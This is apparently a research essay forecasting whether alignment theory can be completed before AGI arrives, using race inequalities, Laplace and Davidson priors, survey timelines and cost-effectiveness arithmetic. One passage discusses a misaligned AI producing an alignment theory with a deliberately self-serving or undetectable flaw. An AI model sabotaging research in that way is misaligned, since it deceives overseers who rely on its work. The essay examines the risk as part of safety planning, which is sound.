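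Newer models did better in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported an average of 82 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks they tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. These are serious weaknesses in a conceptual researcher, but the comparison is loose because Epoch's studies of data centres and benchmarks are very different from agent foundations.

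The nearest thing to an AI-produced result in alignment theory so far comes from Resolution, a startup that wants to extend singular learning theory. To calculate λ, the theory's measure of complexity, Watanabe relied on a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. It says that a change of coordinates can turn a shape with sharp points or crossings into a smooth one. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that Resolution's AI agents wrote a computer-checked proof of this theorem, about 600,000 lines long, in about a week for an estimated $135,000.

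Resolution has since used this work to extend parts of singular learning theory, which is progress a small company could not have afforded a few years ago. But a human researcher first worked with the agents on a 112-page plan that closely followed existing papers, and Hironaka had proved the theorem 62 years earlier. This suggests that AI will help first with the parts of alignment theory that are already most mature.

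### Handing unfinished theory to AI

Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that a theory people would need decades to complete can be worth starting even if AI will take over the research in a few years. The more progress people make on it, the easier it is to tell an AI to continue it. Without that progress, we would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Nesov thinks this matters most for agent foundations and decision theory, because work on today's language models is more likely to pay off soon anyway.

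One reader guessed that short deadlines still make such research about ten times less useful. It also takes time away from testing current systems and working on policy, and theorists have an obvious motive to believe that their work retains its value. Nesov shows that unfinished theory is worth something, but not whether it is worth more than the alternatives.

The same reader worried that a flawed theory could send AI researchers in the wrong direction. Soares's 2015 problem about finding diamonds in a quantum-physical model of the world shows how this might happen. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* argues that language models have largely removed this difficulty because they learn human concepts, including what a diamond is, from human writing. The post also says that making an AI care about the right things remains a problem. An AI that started from the 2014 agenda might spend a great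 deal of effort on the part that no longer matters.

AI researchers may not need a human starting point. When Chen and colleagues gave their agents ideas from people, the results were no better. This is only weak evidence against Nesov, because those agents could test which ideas worked. A good starting point probably matters more when there is no such test.

Other readers asked who would direct the AI researchers. One thought the heads of AI companies will never give computing power to work they don't respect, so theorists should spend more time building credibility. Another replied that several companies compete to sell access to their best models, so outsiders can run their own projects. A third expected companies to keep their strongest models to themselves once those models became useful for cyberattacks or for starting rival businesses. If progress speeds up enough, even a 90-day-old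 model could be far behind.

The most serious objection is that the AI may not be trustworthy. A misaligned AI could produce an alignment theory with a flaw that suited it, or one that was wrong in a way people couldn't detect. Chen and colleagues cite an argument that automated research is most dangerous on this kind of task, because flawed human judgement lets mistakes through. One reader concluded that before handing the research to AI, people should focus on how to verify an approach and how to tell early whether it can work at all. This seems to be the best version of Nesov's proposal, since a precise definition of success would guide an honest AI and make it harder for a dishonest one to mislead us.

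### Work that can wait

Some researchers go further and argue for postponing any work that AI will soon make easy. They compare this to interstellar travel, where a probe launched in 2040 with a better engine could overtake one launched in 2025.

Suppose a project would take eight years with today's tools, and AI halves the work it requires every year.

| Plan | Finished after |
|---|---|
| Start now and keep today's tools | 8 years |
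| Wait one year, then use the tools of that time | 5 years |
| Wait two years, then use the tools of that time | 4 years |
| Wait four years, then use the tools of that time | 4.5 years |
| Start now and switch to better tools each year | 3.1 years |

A researcher, unlike a space probe, can change tools partway through, so starting now and upgrading gives the earliest finish. Waiting is faster only if the researcher who starts now never upgrades. The case for waiting depends on what else the researcher could do with the time. The first year of work completes only an eighth of the project, and that work would take less than seven weeks with the tools available three years later. A researcher who has something more urgent to do should do that first.

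How much research to postpone depends on which parts of it get easier. So far, coding and proving theorems have become easier much faster than choosing good questions has. For this reason, one person who replied to Nesov recommends delaying projects that need a lot of engineering. The same reasoning suggests that alignment theorists should put off long proofs and work on definitions now. But someone who plans a final burst of safety research for when AI is most helpful may miss that moment.

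### The same speed-up can bring the deadline nearer

Anything that helps people do alignment research may also help them build more powerful AI. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours to make a program for training a language model run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a small pilot with a single task, but that task was a direct example of AI development.

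We can write the race as a simple condition. Let W be the years of alignment work that remain at today's pace, including translation, and D the years until the deadline at today's pace. If AI makes alignment work a times as fast and AI development b times as fast, the work is ready in time when

W / a < D / b.

If W is 40 and D is 10, the results are:

| Speed-up for alignment (a) | Speed-up for AI development (b) | Alignment ready after | Deadline after |
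|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 years | 10 years |
| 10 | 10 | 4 years | 1 year |
| 10 | 2 | 4 years | 5 years |

Speeding up both sides equally changes the dates but not the outcome. In this example, alignment has to speed up more than four times as much as AI development. It would need an even larger advantage if some steps couldn't go faster. If people needed three more years to check the theory and persuade companies to use it, alignment in the last row would take seven years and miss the deadline.

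The evidence on which side gains more is mixed. In August, *How much has discovery accelerated?* found some acceleration in mathematics but none in seven public records of how efficient algorithms are, including two for training neural networks quickly. This might suggest that theory gains more, though the public records may miss a great deal because AI companies have good reason to keep their own improvements secret. AI developers can measure success by how fast a program runs or how well a model predicts text, which makes their work easier to automate than conceptual research. At least one company, Anthropic, has tried to slow AI development by limiting how much its public Fable 5 model helps with developing advanced language models, but companies can still use their own models internally.

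The deadline could be close. In November, Zvi (2026) wrote in *AI #195*, a weekly newsletter, that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down, but also that they might not.

Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees that the Riemann proof makes an early date more likely, but is hopeful because AI became superhuman at research before it could act freely in the world. This means there may be a period when AI is clever enough to solve alignment and still safe enough to use. Snider adds that Claude worked on the proof for a long time without supervision and didn't cheat. This is only limited evidence that we could trust it with alignment theory, because a proof checker would have caught a false proof.

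A reader using the name Random Developer doubted that there is a solution for AI to find. If robust alignment of a superintelligence is impossible, or far harder than any theorem so far, we learn little from the proof except that the deadline is closer. Random Developer still thought an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would be excellent news if alignment is solvable, especially if companies slowed work on more powerful systems and put huge resources into alignment instead. That shift would change both sides of the inequality by raising a and lowering b.

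## A forecast worked through with numbers

Nobody knows how long alignment theory will take or when people will need it, so we can only estimate the chance that it will be ready before then. One way is to count how many past programmes met their deadlines. Another is to estimate how long each stage takes and calculate how often the theory would be ready in time.

### Counting the cases

Nine programmes had a date to meet or a threat to beat, and have either ended or produced something people can use. We can count them under three rules:

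- The main count includes every theory-led programme whose success or failure we know.
- The strict count keeps only those whose members set out to find a conceptual or mathematical advance that they did not yet have.
- The loose count adds the atomic bomb and quantum-safe encryption as successes, although the German bomb never came and the quantum threat hasn't come yet.

| Programme | Deadline | Strict | Main | Loose |
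|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leibniz's universal language | Five years, his own forecast | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Machine translation | 1957 to 1959, researchers' forecast | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Fifth Generation computers | 1992 | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| MIRI's 2017 project | AGI, date unknown | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Census privacy | March 2021 | Left out | Success | Success |
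| Spectrum auctions | July 1994 | Left out | Success | Success |
| Apollo's navigation filter | End of the 1960s | Left out | Success | Success |
| Atomic bomb | A German bomb, date unknown | Left out | Left out | Success |
| Quantum-safe encryption | A quantum computer, date unknown | Left out | Left out | Success |

The obvious estimate is successes divided by attempts, but for the strict count that gives zero, which is far too confident after four cases. Laplace's rule of succession is more cautious. After s successes in n attempts, it gives the next attempt a chance of

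(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The rule follows from treating every success rate between 0 and 100 percent as equally likely before we look at any cases. It has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The same assumption also gives an interval that has a 95 percent chance of containing the true rate:

| Count | Successes | Laplace's estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
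| Strict | 0 of 4 | 17% | 0.5–52% |
| Main | 3 of 7 | 44% | 16–76% |
| Loose | 5 of 9 | 55% | 26–81% |

These numbers illustrate a method, but the sample is too small and hand-picked to measure a success rate. The intervals assume that the cases are a random draw from all theory-led programmes, but these are famous ones, and we knew how they ended before we classified them. Reclassifying a single case also changes the main estimate considerably. It falls from 44 to 33 percent if we count the census data as a failure because it came out more than four months late, and rises to 56 percent if we count the Fifth Generation as a success because it built its fast inference machines.

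The starting assumption matters just as much. In the strict count, the 17 percent comes entirely from the imaginary success. Among promising medical findings, 5 percent led to a licensed treatment within 20 years. If we had started from that rate instead, as one imaginary success in 20 attempts, the strict estimate would be 1/24, or 4 percent, and the main estimate would be 4/27, or 15 percent.

The strict count matches agent foundations most closely but has the least data. None of the counts adjusts for how much time a programme had, but we can try to model that directly.

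### Two races in a row

Let T1 be the average remaining theory time, T2 the average translation time and D the average time to the deadline, all in years. Let q be the chance that a usable theory exists. In the simplest model, each event has a constant chance of happening per year, as with the conjectures, so the waiting times are exponential.

First, the theory has to arrive before the deadline. If T1 is 20 and D is 5, the deadline is four times as likely as the theory to arrive in any given week, so the theory arrives first one time in five. In general, the probability that the theory arrives first is D / (D + T1).

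If the theory wins, engineers start a second race against the same deadline. Because the deadline's yearly chance never changes, its expected wait is still D, so the engineers win with a chance of D / (D + T2). We multiply the two chances together, and then by q, because neither race can be won if there is no theory to find:

P = q × D / (D + T1) × D / (D + T2).

Here are some results with q set to 1:

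| T1 | T2 | D | Theory beats the deadline | Engineering then beats it too | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 5 | 20% | 42% | 8% |
| 20 | 7 | 25 | 56% | 78% | 43% |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 71% | 42% | 30% |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 50% | 22% | 11% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 50% | 74% | 37% |

Making theory ten times faster raises P from 8 to 30 percent if the deadline stays at five years. If the same AI systems also bring the deadline forward to two years, most of the gain disappears. Once theory is faster, translation becomes the main obstacle. With a T2 of 7 and a D of 5, even a theory that arrived tomorrow would have only a 42 percent chance of becoming usable engineering in time.

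### When is the deadline?

Forecasts of D differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) expected it in 2047.

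The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects AGI much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

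Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with AI responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. They take this to mean that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance of that by November. They published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, but they doubt that any would change the overall picture.

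The panel answered before METR's estimate and before the wave of mathematical results in the second half of the year. Forecasters like these have also recently expected slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. In November 2026, Claude models helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems.

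That record favours the shorter forecasts, but it comes mostly from benchmarks, mathematics and revenue. The panel's question is about every office job, and Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth so far. Some who expect a longer wait argue that AI research will run short of computing power and real-world data, however quickly AI can think.

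The short forecasts have also been unstable. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their dates for AGI later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the group's August forecasts, published in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Brendan Halstead gave a 60 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by 2035. Three months later, the whole group expected something more powerful than an automated coder in 2027.

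To use these forecasts in the model, we convert them into average waits, D. As with the conjectures, the median is 0.693 times the average. The panel's median of 2050 is 24 years from the end of 2026, which makes D about 35. Halstead's August figures give an average of three to five years, so 5 is a reasonable middle value. A 50 percent chance of full white-collar automation within one year gives a D of about 1.4.

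### Running the model on the evidence

The historical values for T1 are just as far apart. Famous mathematical conjectures took an average of 100 years to resolve, by one estimate, while cryptographers took 11 years to get from Shor's algorithm to Regev's lattice problem. Mathematics has moved much faster since mid-2026. If 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems are solved in six months, and that rate continues, the average remaining wait is 1.3 years. That rate probably won't hold for all the remaining problems, because the easier ones tend to be solved first.

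For T2, Project Hindsight suggests roughly 13 years from a directed scientific result to a weapon in service, and the delay from a paper to a patent that cites it averages about 7 years. No historical case supports a T2 of 1 year, but it shows what would happen if AI also sped up the translation of research into engineering.

There is little evidence about q. Updating on twelve years of alignment theory left a 46 percent chance that a usable theory never arrives, but that figure came mostly from the assumption we started with. This table uses a q of 50 percent:

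| Basis for T1 and T2 | T1 | T2 | P if D = 35 | P if D = 5 | P if D = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous conjectures, then weapons | 100 | 13 | 9% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| Lattice cryptography, then patents | 11 | 7 | 32% | 7% | 0.9% |
| AI's recent pace in mathematics, then patents | 1.3 | 7 | 40% | 17% | 4% |
| AI's recent pace, with fast translation | 1.3 | 1 | 47% | 33% | 15% |

The highest figure is about 700 times the lowest, so any single estimate of P mostly reflects the choice of inputs. But P is low in nearly every row of the short-deadline column, and exceeds 5 percent only if AI greatly speeds up both theory and translation.

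The bottom two rows also assume that AI can work on alignment theory as well as it works on precisely stated conjectures, and there is little sign of that so far. They are hard to reconcile with the panel's date too, because AGI is unlikely to be 35 years away if AI can do foundational research at that speed.

In the hardest cases, slowing AI development would help more than speeding up theory. In the second row with a D of 1.4 years, P is 0.9 percent. Making theory ten times faster would raise P to about 5 percent, while a pause that increased D to 11 years would raise it to about 15 percent. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, partly because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher.

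### Where the model could mislead

Every assumption in the model is a simplification, and most of them push the answer in a predictable direction.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Effect on P |
|---|---|---|
| The theory is equally likely to arrive in any year | It needs several steps in sequence | Lower |
| The deadline is equally likely to arrive in any year | It comes on a predictable date | Lower if the date is near, higher if it is far off |
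| Twelve years of past work give no head start | Theorists are already partway there | Higher |
| Translation begins only when the theory is finished | Engineers start on partial results | Higher |
| Theory time and translation time are unrelated | A clear theory is both quicker to find and easier to use | Higher |
| Theory time and the deadline are unrelated | The AI that speeds up theory also brings the deadline nearer | Usually lower |
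| Everyone who needs the engineering adopts it | One developer declines | Lower |
| The theory is worthless after the deadline | Regulation and oversight keep the first AGI in check for some years | Higher |

Some of these effects are large. Suppose the 20 years of theory consist of four steps in a row, averaging five years each. If D is also 5, each step has an even chance of finishing before the deadline, so the chance that all four do is one in 16, or about 6 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single step. That drop is a serious problem for agent foundations if Soares is right that some confusions can't be resolved until others have been.

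A predictable deadline makes less difference. With a T1 of 20 and a T2 of 7, P falls from 8.3 to 6.5 percent if the deadline comes in exactly five years rather than five on average, and rises from 43 to 57 percent if it comes in exactly 25 rather than 25 on average. A random deadline sometimes gives a slow programme extra time, which helps most when the deadline is expected soon.

We should also average P over the possible deadlines instead of averaging the deadlines first. With lattice cryptography's T1, a D of 35 gives 32 percent and a D of 1.4 gives 0.9 percent. Someone who thinks these two deadlines are equally likely should put P at about 16 percent. Putting the average D of 18 into the formula would give 22 percent, which is too high.

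### Davidson's priors

Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had already used reference classes to forecast AI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), though to estimate D and not T1. Davidson imagined someone who had been isolated since 1956 and knew only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI. If each year counts as an attempt, then after 64 failures Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20 percent chance by 2036.

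Davidson rejected this answer because the same rule would have given AGI a 50 percent chance in the first year of research. Laplace's rule has the same weakness in our tally. Davidson's solution was to choose a more sensible starting chance. If that chance is 1 in N, then after f years of failure the chance of success within the next n years is

n / (N + f + n − 1).

Davidson took values for N from four reference classes. The most relevant was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Davidson listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, and suggested 50 as an optimistic value for N and 300 as a conservative one that allows for failures missing from the list. Mathematical conjectures gave an N of about 170, but Davidson considered this class the least informative because solving a conjecture is so unlike building AGI.

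An N of 300 gives a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson also tried counting attempts by researchers' working years or by computing power. Both were growing quickly, so the estimate came out two to four times as high. The final estimate was about 8 percent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent.

We can apply the same formula to alignment theory, counting each of the 12 years since MIRI's first agenda as a failure. If N is 50, the chances of a usable theory are 8 percent within five years and 28 percent by 2050. If N is 300, they are 2 and 7 percent. These figures cover only the theory, not the work of turning it into engineering. The chances would rise if we counted researchers' working years and treated AI systems as researchers, but then we would need to know how much of a theorist's work an AI can do.

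A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to Davidson's model, called the method useless because nobody can say what the "first trial" of building AGI is, let alone give it a sensible probability. Davidson had anticipated part of this objection and argued that research doesn't have to be a literal series of attempts, because the formula describes how we spread our belief over the amount of work that might be needed. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but Davidson admits that choosing N still depends on judgement.

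The forecast no longer reflects current opinion well. Five years after Davidson gave AGI an 8 percent chance by 2036, Lifland and colleagues gave a similar milestone at least a 35 percent chance by the end of 2027. Davidson had offered the figure only as a starting point for people to adjust. A low starting estimate for alignment theory could turn out to be just as wrong, but people would have a comparable reason to raise it only after seeing progress on the theory.

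### Why a small chance can be worth paying for

A low P doesn't settle whether to fund the research. We also need to know how much the research changes P and how much a theory would help:

reduction in risk = (P with the programme − P without it) × reduction in risk if the theory is ready in time.

Suppose a programme costs $200 million and raises P from 4 to 5 percent. P is above zero without the programme because others might find the theory anyway. Suppose also that having the theory in time would cut the risk of AI killing everyone from 20 to 10 percent. The programme then reduces that risk by 0.1 percentage points. With about 8 billion people alive, it saves an expected 8 million lives, at $25 each. These inputs are invented, but even if the programme's effect on P were a thousand times smaller, the cost would be $25,000 a life, far less than rich governments routinely spend to prevent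 a death.

This test is too easy to pass. When the stakes are this high, even a small, invented probability of success makes almost any project look worth funding. A funder should instead compare theory with other ways of reducing the same risk. If spending the $200 million on testing current models would cut the risk by 0.3 percentage points, testing is the better choice. Theory can also do harm by speeding up AI capabilities, as Wei Dai feared.

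In this model, extra effort to speed up theory helps most when the theory and the deadline are about equally far away. With a D of 5, halving T1 from five years to two and a half raises the theory's chance of arriving before the deadline by about 17 percentage points. Halving it from 100 years to 50 adds only about 4 points. Halving it from six months to three also adds about 4 points, because the theory would probably have arrived in time anyway.

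For the same reason, a theorist may sensibly plan for a deadline that is probably too late. In the example with two equally likely deadlines, about 97 percent of the chance of success comes from the case where D is 35. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) makes the general argument that people should weigh each possible date by its probability and by how much good their work would do if that date were correct, which Forethought calls leverage. Longer timelines leave more time to improve conceptual understanding, and postponing some of the work that would be useful in those cases has drawbacks.

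Forethought thinks efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably have the most leverage if fully automated AI research is two to ten years away. Experienced researchers who can start immediately should plan for the near end of that range, because there would be less time to train anyone else. Funders should plan for the far end, because they would have more time to spend money well. A theorist who could do equally good work on current systems therefore has a stronger reason to switch than one whose only real talent is for theory.
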